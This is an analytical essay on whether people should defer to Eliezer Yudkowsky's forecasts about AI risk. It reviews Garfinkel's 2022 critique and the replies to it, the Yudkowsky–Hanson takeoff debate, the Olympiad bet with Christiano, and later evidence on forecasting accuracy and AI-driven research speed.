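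In an essay published on 19 June 2022, Garfinkel argued that people estimating the danger from AI shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a large amount of time on the subject. Judging by the replies that quote it, the post originally said "a reasonable amount of time", which made the claim stronger. He noted that Yudkowsky was not asking anyone to defer to him.

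Garfinkel thought too much deference would do harm, because people who are too sure of catastrophe may neglect other risks, suffer needless anxiety, and make their field look like a cult. He himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage.

He supported the argument with six examples, which he acknowledged were cherry-picked, and said that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought selecting bad predictions was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his good ones. He also thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would end up wanting to correct something in the post.

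Even when a writer admits to cherry-picking, readers don't know how much to discount the result. One commenter compared the post to hiring an investigator to list all the bad things a widely admired woman has done. Such a list means little unless readers know how hard the investigator looked and what the same search would have found about anyone else. A perfectly calibrated person who makes 200 predictions with 90 per cent confidence will still get about twenty wrong, which is enough material for a damning essay.

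### Nanotechnology and the small team

The first two examples were predictions that had plainly failed. In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He was virtually certain that somebody would misuse it, and he wanted superintelligent AI to come first. Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded.

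The obvious reply is that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the guess and had written most of the essay at 17. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared Garfinkel's use of it to digging up someone's old school essay. As a teenager, Habryka had believed that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Bensinger added that Eric Drexler, the leading authority on nanotechnology, had been about as overconfident. Yudkowsky had reported Drexler's date as 2015 and later as 2013.

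Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age in the post, and he didn't accept the comparison. Very few teenagers conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then spend years of their working life on it. The belief also closely resembled what Yudkowsky was now saying about AI. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for acting on the belief, and that an equally confident student who did nothing would look worse. He may be right, but Yudkowsky built an organisation around the prediction, which shows that he meant it and makes it harder to dismiss as a passing teenage opinion.

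A failed prediction of extinction should count against whoever made it, even though no one would be left to notice a successful one. Suppose your friend is 99 per cent sure that a device in the room is a bomb with an even chance of going off each minute. Such a bomb would stay quiet for ten minutes only once in 1,024 times, so after ten quiet minutes the chance that your friend is right falls from 99 per cent to about 9 per cent. Another commenter had wondered whether such failures should count, but more or less gave up the objection after a similar example.

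Garfinkel's second example was about timelines. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his institute's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010." The institute planned a programming language called Flare to help build the AI, and Yudkowsky wrote a long paper on how a general intelligence might be organised. In 2005 he still thought a successor to this theory might let a very small team succeed. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work built on any of this, though he admitted he hadn't read the technical papers properly.

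Habryka pointed out that the 2001 text presented its date as only a guess, and he didn't think 2020 was a crazy estimate at the time. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who had followed Yudkowsky on a mailing list since about 2003, had found the premise of Flare ludicrous but said that almost no work went into it. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky had preferred designs based on logic because people might be able to prove them safe, and had never said that other methods couldn't work. Bensinger conceded the most, calling it "very dumb" to expect the institute's first untested idea to produce AGI, though he didn't blame a 21-year-old for trying.

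Kokotajlo later argued that the same early dates counted in Yudkowsky's favour. In 1999 Yudkowsky had given 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level, when nearly everyone else thought the idea was ridiculous or too distant to bother with. If AGI arrives in the 2020s, as Kokotajlo expected, Yudkowsky was much closer than they were, but the defence depends on that forecast being right.

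### The 2008 claims about takeoff

Garfinkel's third example was Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had been far too confident that AI progress would be sudden, would happen inside one project, and would need little computing power. He thought the following decade counted against all three claims, but he listed the example as disputable because nobody yet knew that the predictions were wrong.

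Habryka replied that they were approximately right. He still expected highly discontinuous progress, and he objected to listing a position that many researchers held alongside two obvious mistakes. He also said Christiano thought Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano joined the discussion to correct him, explaining that he had said this about Hanson's timelines but had also listed ways in which the world had come to look more like Hanson predicted, particularly on whether progress would be continuous and spread across many projects. Habryka then amended his comment.

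The misunderstanding was easy to make because the 2008 debate covered several questions, and neither man had won on all of them.

| Question in the 2008 debate | Opinions in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Will progress be gradual and spread across many projects? | Christiano and Garfinkel thought Hanson looked better. Habryka and Bensinger still expected a sharp jump. |
| Does AI need a lot of computing power and data? | Garfinkel thought Hanson was closer. Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky had underestimated computing power. |
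| Can one simple design handle many subjects? | Gwern thought Yudkowsky was closer. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson had put too much faith in separate modules. |
| When will advanced AI arrive? | Christiano thought Hanson's predictions looked bad. |

Gwern argued that a modern neural network has a general design that fits into a few dozen lines of code, and that one such design has replaced the specialised programs once used in whole fields. Hanson had expected many specialised systems and had praised Cyc, which now looks like a dead end. But Gwern also described these networks as running on vastly more computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a small team building advanced AI in a basement.

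Bensinger's assessment is especially useful because he partly argued against his own side. He thought Yudkowsky deserved to lose credit for failing to foresee the success of deep learning, relative to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In Bensinger's view, Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about finding a clean, understandable route to AGI, and so had underestimated how much computing power it would need and overestimated how much an AI improving its own code would matter.

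Yet Bensinger still agreed with Yudkowsky that AGI would bring a large, sharp jump in ability, even though he had dropped much of the mechanism Yudkowsky had offered for it. Someone who accepted fast takeoff on trust in 2008 would not have known which parts of Yudkowsky's argument the conclusion depended on.

### Two arguments for danger

The next two examples were arguments, so they could not be proved right or wrong by the passing of a date. Garfinkel thought that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky had treated the case for AI catastrophe as close to decisive. Yudkowsky later recalled putting the danger at around 50 per cent at the time. Garfinkel believed that the arguments of the day relied on fast takeoff as a central premise and had too many gaps to support that much confidence.

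Habryka found the original arguments sound. He put the chance of AI catastrophe above 50 per cent, so he thought Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident. He also couldn't remember anyone writing that takeoff had to be fast, and thought the case was much the same whether AI took one week or four years to go far beyond human intelligence. Garfinkel replied by quoting a 2016 exchange between Yudkowsky and Caplan, in which Yudkowsky listed rapid gains in capability among the reasons to worry. Garfinkel also noted that many of the classic papers had "intelligence explosion" in their titles.

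Habryka then agreed that a takeoff lasting between a week and ten years was a core premise, and that things would look very different if AI spent five years or more at roughly human level. That range includes a four-year takeoff, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call slow, so he and Garfinkel disagreed less than they seemed to. Habryka was defending the claim that AI could be disastrous even if takeoff lasted a few years, while Garfinkel was mainly criticising people's earlier confidence that takeoff would be extremely sudden.

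The fifth example concerned "coherence arguments", which start from the fact that inconsistent preferences can cost a person money. A customer who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea could pay a penny for each swap and end up with her original drink, three pence poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as though maximising the average value of some quantity, which economists call utility.

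Yudkowsky featured an argument of this kind prominently in a 2016 introduction to AI risk. Many people took it to mean that a sufficiently intelligent AI must relentlessly pursue some goal and will therefore seek power. The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah had objected that this doesn't follow, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a machine that switches itself off every morning is consistent if it values being off in the morning most, but it poses no threat. Garfinkel found the objection convincing and concluded that Yudkowsky had again overrated an argument.

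Shah himself then gave the best answer to the example, suggesting that the 2016 talk might have been a compressed version of a different argument. In that argument, people will build AI to achieve things, and a system that achieves things will probably have goals separate from its beliefs about the world. If those goals are bad, the system will be dangerous. Shah had some sympathy for this argument, though much less than Yudkowsky seemed to have.

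Habryka had spent more than five hours looking into the question and didn't think Yudkowsky had ever claimed that the theorem was enough by itself. If Habryka is right, Yudkowsky's mistake was in how he explained the argument. Shah recalled that similar wording had misled him into believing the weaker argument for a while.

### Had Yudkowsky admitted his mistakes?

Garfinkel's last example was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his poor predictions into account. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003 and had described his early errors, but as Garfinkel remembered it, those essays were about why he had taken so long to worry about misaligned AI, rather than why he had been wrong about nanotechnology or about how soon his team could build AGI.

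Habryka and Bensinger thought this was unfair. Bensinger cited a 20,000-word series on Yudkowsky's youthful mistakes, with titles such as "My Childhood Death Spiral" and "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". Habryka found a passage, which he admitted was obscure, where Yudkowsky looks back on his early forecasts and says what he has since learned about cognitive biases and probability. Yudkowsky still believed the claims in the later examples, and Habryka saw no sense in asking him to admit errors he didn't think he had made.

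These replies weaken the example a good deal. Garfinkel was looking for something narrower, an essay in which Yudkowsky explained what his mistake about nanotechnology had taught him about forecasting extinction from AI, and nobody in the discussion produced one. Even if Yudkowsky had learned from his errors, they would remain part of his record, but there would be reason to expect fewer in future.

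Another commenter proposed a seventh example, from physics. Yudkowsky had written that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics was obviously true, and had been scathing about physicists who disagreed. Christiano thought this was a poor test of a track record, since nothing had happened to prove Yudkowsky wrong and many-worlds still looked likely. But he agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, because it made no sense to compare many-worlds with the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, which astronomers can confirm by direct observation.

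### "The price of entry"

Ngo rejected Garfinkel's method altogether. He thought that opening a new subject was very different from forecasting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry." In his view, people with cleaner records had mostly avoided making big claims, often because they had not come up with the early ideas. He recommended deferring to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, while allowing for Yudkowsky's tendency to be overconfident.

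Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but denied that this made his probabilities unusually reliable. The first person to take seriously the idea that covid escaped from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may become attached to their theories, and some people are early because they need less evidence than others to be convinced. By 2022 the effective altruism community already took AI risk seriously, and Garfinkel thought it now mattered whether the chance of everyone dying was 5 per cent or 99 per cent, a question on which an original thinker can be a poor guide.

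Ngo thought the strongest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour was that effective altruists had moved a long way towards his views over the previous decade. Garfinkel answered a similar point from Gwern with a hypothetical example. Suppose that in 2020 one analyst puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50 per cent, while most people say 1 per cent. Russia then invades Ukraine, and the others raise their estimates to 4 per cent. They have moved towards the analyst's estimate, but the analyst may still have been the worst calibrated of them all if nothing known in 2020 justified such a high number.

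Ngo's evidence has two further weaknesses. If some people moved towards Yudkowsky's views because they deferred to him, citing their agreement as support for him counts his opinion twice. Opinion also didn't move towards him on every subject. Many more people worried about AI in 2022 than in 2000, but many researchers stopped expecting a fast takeoff over the same period, so Ngo's reasoning would count against Yudkowsky on takeoff speed.

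Ngo's objection that people report different kinds of views is harder to answer. Some report their independent impressions, while others report all-things-considered views, which are usually more moderate. People in the second group tend to look better calibrated, even if they have contributed nothing of their own. Newcomers who choose whom to trust based on moderate numbers may therefore defer to people who are themselves deferring to others.

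Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to about AGI from about 2004 to 2014 and had been in the top ten since. He later decided that Bostrom had probably been slightly better in that first period. He defined the subject loosely, including takeoff speeds as well as timelines, technical alignment work and the chance of catastrophe. He compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, the physicist who expected the Nazis to win the war but saw years before anyone else that an atomic bomb was coming.

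Kokotajlo ranked Yudkowsky highly but also described him as "pretty overconfident not just now but historically" and as poor at understanding other people's positions. He advised people to move towards Yudkowsky's estimates without adopting them, and to conclude that humanity was probably doomed, but not with 99 per cent probability. When another commenter asked which good predictions justified the high ranking, Kokotajlo's main example was the early date for AGI.

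One participant thought everyone was forgetting Soares, who entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and arrived at very similar views. Another replied that this added little independent evidence, because someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky was unlikely to become director of MIRI. The first commenter still defended Soares's ability as a researcher, whatever his job. Both could be right, since Soares may have reached his views for good reasons even if MIRI would not have made him director without them.

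### What Garfinkel took back

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a long list of second thoughts. He accepted that his main claim was "importantly under-supported". Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments, which are good reasons to trust him. Garfinkel had judged that Yudkowsky's bad predictions at least cancelled out these reasons, but he had not shown how to weigh the two against each other.

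He also regretted not explaining how he had found his examples. A few years earlier he had read through old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and had come away thinking that Yudkowsky had been guided by a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology at each stage of his career. After "Death with Dignity" he wrote down the cases that came to mind. He then realised he couldn't defend the claim about every stage, so he presented the examples as cherry-picked. Habryka noted that the only two clear failures came from the same early period, which is weak evidence of a lifelong pattern.

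Garfinkel said he should have made his claim about takeoff more specific. He meant that it was unreasonable to be very confident of a fast takeoff in the early or mid-2000s, because its supporters had not yet dealt with many possible objections. Some people became much more sympathetic to slow takeoff once other writers published those objections, which suggested that the objections were serious. His claim is about what the arguments could support at the time, so even a fast takeoff next year would not refute it.

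Bensinger disagreed. He thought a few simple facts had always justified great confidence in a fast takeoff, including how powerful general intelligence has been in human history and how badly human minds do many things. Yudkowsky had said that Christiano's new arguments seemed obviously invalid and didn't change his mind, so their late publication didn't prove that he had overlooked anything. Another commenter asked why, if the flaw was so obvious, Yudkowsky couldn't explain it in a way that convinced Christiano.

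Garfinkel was also willing to add caveats to the coherence example or drop it, but he stood by the rest. He still thought people should publicly discuss the track records of influential thinkers, and that Yudkowsky's showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

He added that Yudkowsky's large and probably good influence on the world was no extra reason to believe him. If Yudkowsky had never published anything, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, his beliefs would be exactly as reliable as they are now. One reply was that Yudkowsky published these ideas because he thought they were important, and that he deserves credit for being right about that. This is a fair point about his judgement of what matters, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long a takeoff would last.

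### Judging claims instead of the person

Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with *AGI Ruin* on the same day as Garfinkel's post. Ngo told people to read the list instead of Garfinkel's essay. He expected many other alignment researchers to share Christiano's agreements, and he thought these counted significantly in favor of Yudkowsky's record. Garfinkel also thought Christiano's post was more useful than his own, but he saw no need to choose between them. He thought non-experts needed to hear about both arguments and track records, because they form their views partly from arguments and partly by deferring.

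Judging Yudkowsky's claims one at a time lets a reader find him convincing on how hard it is to control a superintelligent machine but unconvincing on how quickly one would appear. A single deference weight for everything he says would hide this difference. But a reader who can't follow the technical points may just accept Christiano's opinion of each claim, and would then be deferring to Christiano.

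### The argument returns in 2025

In November 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on decision theory for AI safety, published *The problem of graceful deference* on LessWrong. He called Yudkowsky "the best strategic thinker on the topic of existential risk from AGI" but argued that deferring to him had gone badly. He thought people had followed Yudkowsky in putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI.

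He used his own career as one example. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a chain of technical reasons. He now wished he had said it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting, and he knew some mathematics. The technical reasons were also true, but leaving out the deference made it look as though more people had reached the same conclusion independently.

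The compliment to Yudkowsky attracted most of the argument. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, listed five strategic mistakes that he said had seemed obvious to him at the time:

- Yudkowsky aimed to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AI too.
- He thought a small team could win that race despite the extra burden of making its AI safe.
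- He expected faster progress on hard problems than anyone achieved, even in decision theory, which he had worked on himself.
- He wrote so confidently that he encouraged too much deference, and did not explicitly push back against it.
- He concentrated on one danger, an AI with the wrong goals taking over, and neglected many others.

The second of these is close to Garfinkel's example of the small team, but Dai was criticising choices of strategy more than forecasts. He suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background a strategist needs but less good at choosing a strategy. Benson-Tilsen thought that being good at explaining the background was strong evidence of being good at choosing a strategy. He considered Yudkowsky the best strategist available, but also thought people had deferred to him too much. Another commenter wasn't sure that Yudkowsky's work had left the world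 better off, because one of its main effects seemed to be drawing young people into AI.

Dai's complaint about style conflicts with what Garfinkel and Bensinger had written in 2022. Garfinkel said that Yudkowsky had often expressed concern about excessive deference, and Bensinger pointed out that *AGI Ruin* asks for people who could have written it themselves without prompting. The disagreement may be one of emphasis, because a writer can tell readers to think for themselves and still sound so certain that many of them don't.

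Much of the 2025 exchange was a misunderstanding. Dai thought Benson-Tilsen was justifying deference to Yudkowsky, but Benson-Tilsen had mentioned Yudkowsky to show that deference can fail even when people choose the best person to defer to. Neither of them was discussing takeoff speed. But if Benson-Tilsen is right, deferring to even the most trustworthy thinker is risky, because everyone who does so will make the same mistakes.

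### Using the record to judge takeoff speed

By the end of the 2022 discussion, nobody disputed that Yudkowsky had been wrong about when nanotechnology would arrive, or that his institute had not built AGI by 2010. Several people who admired him also accepted that he tended to be overconfident. Participants still disagreed about how much this should lower trust in him. Settling that would have required weighing his failures against his successes, but Garfinkel had decided against such a review because it would take too long.

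Yudkowsky's track record is least helpful on takeoff speed. Habryka expected a sudden jump, so he counted Yudkowsky's 2008 position as approximately correct, while Garfinkel thought a sudden jump unlikely and so counted it as overconfident and probably wrong. Each judged an unresolved prediction partly by his own view of the answer. A newcomer who hopes to form a view on takeoff from Yudkowsky's record can't use either judgment without first deciding whether to trust Habryka or Garfinkel.

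A fairer test would draw dated claims at random from what Yudkowsky, Hanson, Christiano and others wrote in the same years. Judges who didn't know who wrote each claim could then score the ones whose outcomes are now known. This would give a better idea of who was overconfident about technology in general. It would still be weak evidence about takeoff, because most of what these writers disagree about hasn't happened yet.

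## How have the forecasts that people deferred to fared since?

Some of the predictions that people argued about in 2022 can now be checked, mostly those about timelines or how developers build AI. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so every forecast of its speed is still unresolved. In the table, "so far" marks a verdict that later events could reverse.

| Forecaster | Claim | What it concerns | Position in October 2026 |
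|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | A small team will build the decisive AI | How people build AI | Failed so far |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | It will need little computing power | How people build AI | Failed for the AI people have built |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Gains will stay inside one project | Takeoff | Failed so far |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | The change will be sudden | Takeoff speed | Unresolved |
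| Yudkowsky (2008) | AI improving itself will drive the change | Takeoff speed | Unresolved |
| Hanson | Brain emulations are slightly likelier to come first | Timelines | Failed so far |
| Hanson | Many projects will share ideas and gains | Takeoff | Held so far |
| Christiano | Weaker AI will be valuable before powerful AI exists | Takeoff speed | Held so far |
| Christiano | The world economy will double in four years before it doubles in one | Takeoff speed | Unresolved |
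| Cotra | Transformative AI has a median date of about 2050 | Timelines | Unresolved, but Cotra has abandoned the date |
| Davidson | Going from 20 to 100 per cent automation will take about three years | Takeoff speed | Unresolved |
| AI Futures Project | AI could beat the best programmers in early 2027 and be superintelligent within about a year | Timelines and takeoff speed | Not yet due |

### The 2008 debate

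Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson is easier to score than most arguments about AI because one book contains nearly all of it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, searches the book's roughly 700 pages for predictions on which strong evidence had since arrived. For each prediction, the reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by the next 15 years. Hanson came out slightly ahead, though the reviewer thought weighting the topics differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

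Christiano had assessed the debate in 2022. He thought Yudkowsky looked better on timelines and on general-purpose designs, but worse on the claim that a small group could take over the world. AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, and he wrote that nine people doing this looked "even more improbable and crazy than it did then". Another participant objected that in software, teams of ten often beat teams of a thousand. Christiano agreed that very few people had built GPT-2, but said it was nowhere near taking over the world. He added that larger projects needed enormous contracts for computing power and that many laboratories had similarly good methods. He didn't consider the question settled, but he thought the evidence was clearly going against the small-group claim.

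Yudkowsky's claim about computing power has done worse. During the debate he roughly estimated that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. But progress since 2012 has depended on ever larger machines. According to the review, the computation used in training runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times. Even a comparatively frugal AI start-up buys hardware that would have been the most powerful supercomputer in the world in 2008.

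These facts refute a forecast about how people would build AI, but not the claim that a good enough designer could build it on an old desktop. Yudkowsky later blamed the heavy use of computing on the researchers' limitations, which an AI that designs AI might not share. This matters for takeoff because a system that could make itself a thousand times more efficient by rewriting its code wouldn't have to wait for new chips.

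Yudkowsky also expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them, because AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that they had little to trade. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then converge, after which sharing becomes easy. AI designs have since converged. Most leading systems now use one kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Companies also sell their best tools. Christiano pointed out that by 2022 developers were selling AI that helps programmers instead of keeping it to themselves. This is closer to what Hanson expected than to a secret project.

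People still disagree about whether one AI can easily pass on what it has learned to another. The reviewer thought it could, citing image-generating models that users merge by averaging their weights. Commenters replied that averaging works only if the models share a starting point and early training, and that developers usually train a new language model from scratch.

The claim that takeoff would start suddenly depended partly on how many ideas were still missing. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, of which perhaps one or two were important, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones. That fits Hanson's view, but both systems are well below the level at which Yudkowsky expected the jump.

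Hanson made serious mistakes too. He expected AI to use Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing and don't need Cyc. Christiano criticised Hanson's timeline of about 300 years. Hanson had reached that estimate by asking researchers in various fields how far they had come towards human-level performance.

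Hanson has continued to expect a long wait. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later forecast of his that, if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition within the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy would double every few months or faster. Hanson could be wrong by centuries about when takeoff starts and still be right that it lasts for years.

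Both men can point to evidence for their views on the value of human knowledge. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero, but Hanson called it very weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools could make quick progress without human knowledge. Hanson can point to language models, which are much less narrow and learn from a large share of everything people have written. The reviewer thought neither man had made a clear enough prediction to claim victory.

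Forecasters' memories of their own predictions are unreliable. Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a part of the brain for designing cars, and he cited GPT-3 as evidence that he had been right about how widely one design can generalise. The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere, but nobody could have checked it using the book.

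The reviewer drew a lesson about methods. Hanson's successful predictions came from economics, which had already produced successful predictions about other technologies. Yudkowsky wrongly inferred from human evolution that computing power would matter little. His comparison between humans and chimpanzees, the most influential argument for fast takeoff, is also an inference from evolution. The earlier mistake doesn't show that this comparison is wrong, but it is a reason to trust arguments of this kind less.

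Yudkowsky admitted part of the error in 2021, when he wrote that AI based on deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had claimed when arguing against Hanson. He concluded that reality could be more extreme than the claims he was sure of, so AI might not have to be far above human level before it took off. He didn't take the error as a reason to doubt fast takeoff.

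### Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project

Fewer of the predictions in the later reports have resolved, because most of their dates are still in the future. Transformative AI could still arrive in 2050, but anyone who quotes that date on Cotra's authority is deferring to an opinion she no longer holds. One of her inputs was clearly wrong, since algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed.

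The three-year takeoff that Davidson forecast starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks across the economy, and nobody has shown that AI has reached this point. His forecast may still need changing, because it depends on Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for AGI. If AI is arriving sooner because that estimate was too high, his model also implies a shorter takeoff.

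The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier since it published "AI 2027". If 2027 passes without superhuman programmers, the scenario's timeline will have been wrong, but its account of the year after they appear will remain untested.

### The Olympiad bet

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement about takeoff into bets and found it very hard. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on economic growth but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

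Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition in which secondary-school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in 2022. He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent, and Christiano later took Yudkowsky's figure to be exactly 16. Christiano gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

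In July 2025 both Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the company's model worked under the same time limits as the students, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A public prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

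Yudkowsky won, but the result should move people only a little. He gave the outcome a probability of 16 per cent and Christiano gave it 8 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 2, so the odds that Yudkowsky is the better guide should at most double. Someone who began at even odds would move to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, while someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of Christiano would still favour him by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 / 84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and someone at even odds would have moved only to 52 per cent in his favour.

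Doubling the odds is probably too much. One commenter suggested multiplying them by about 1.05, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, and moved to a footnote, with a caveat, his suggestion that people should double Yudkowsky's weight. He had never worked on theorem proving and described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about it. He was also uneasy that Yudkowsky hadn't taken the more unusual side. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 per cent, in which case the result supports their judgment as much as Yudkowsky's.

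Christiano connected the bet to takeoff speed by writing in advance that a gold medal might raise his credence in "hard takeoff" from 30 per cent to 50, because it would suggest that takeoff depended more on social facts and engineering effort than on the smooth growth of machine learning. Going from odds of 3 to 7 to even odds implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so one medal is far from decisive. Going from 30 per cent to 90 would take a combined ratio of 21, equivalent to between four and five independent results that each double the odds.

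Christiano also explained why the bet was a poor test of whether progress is continuous. He expects smooth progress in crowded fields where a lot of money is at stake, but few people had invested in theorem proving, and it had almost no trend to extrapolate.

General language models won gold, and Wei said OpenAI had not used a narrow method designed for the task. This makes the result more relevant to timelines than a win by a specialised program would have been, but not obviously more relevant to takeoff. In 2022 some commenters had thought a specialised program might get gold through luck. One of them, who had helped judge a similar competition, pointed out that the five easiest problems of 2015 included two in geometry that a machine could solve by routine calculation, so such a program might have scored 35 points out of 42 without being able to solve the hardest problem.

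However, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress. Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and these were no harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If so, Yudkowsky might have lost the bet on a different set of problems, and the medals don't show a sudden jump. Christiano's scepticism about the hardest problem also looks better founded than his scepticism about gold. Two rival companies reached the same score in the same month, which is closer to Hanson's prediction of shared progress than to one project leaving the rest behind.

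Yudkowsky has made few other bets that anyone can score. He wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they discovered in 2012. His $100 bet with Caplan, at even odds, is about whether the world will end before 2030. Its outcome will be weak evidence of his calibration, because the odds people accept on the end of the world don't reveal how likely they think it is.

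### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano predicted that when AI takes over AI research from people, AI will at first improve at about the same pace as before. Developers can now begin to test this prediction. He reasoned that if AI were much faster than people at this work, it would have taken over sooner. He thought human culture had overtaken biological evolution in the same way, which Yudkowsky disputed.

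In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

The lack of a doubling shouldn't surprise either side. If AI does 26 per cent of the work instantly and the researchers spend all their time on the other 74 per cent, they produce about 1.35 times as much (1 / 0.74). By this simple calculation, output doubles only when AI does half the work, and the gain is smaller if people have to check the results or wait for computing time.

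Anthropic's 26 per cent also doesn't mean that Davidson's takeoff has begun, although it is above his threshold of 20 per cent. His threshold refers to cognitive tasks across the whole economy that AI could readily do without people, whereas Anthropic counted supervised work inside one company whose staff are unusually good at using AI.

Epoch AI has measured progress more broadly, with an index that combines many tests of AI. It reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later estimate, from September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress sped up once and has been fairly steady since. If AI were already improving itself in a runaway loop, the yearly gain should be growing, assuming a point on the index represents about the same amount of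 progress at every level.

Steady progress is weak evidence about takeoff because both sides expected it. Yudkowsky said in the 2021 exchange that his story looked like business as usual until the world suddenly started to end, while in Christiano's story growth stayed smooth to the end. Both would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. Suppose Ana gives fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance, and thinks the progress of 2026 was 80 per cent likely if takeoff will be fast and 90 per cent likely if it will be slow. Her credence in fast takeoff should then fall to about 28 per cent.

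Other observations would change her view much more. If AI did nearly all AI research for several years while progress accelerated gradually and the economy grew at 20 per cent a year, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's account. The strongest evidence against Christiano's would be a laboratory's systems going from helping with research to far surpassing every human researcher within a month. Neither has happened, and if Yudkowsky is right, people might have very little time to use the second observation.

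### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

Nobody can score forecasts of takeoff yet, so people might defer to whoever has done best on questions with known answers. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* recommends something close to this, and claims that expertise usually gives forecasters only a small advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute has since collected data on both points.

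The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting other events, and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 whose answers were known by mid-2025. None of the published results concerns takeoff speed.

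Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
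| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

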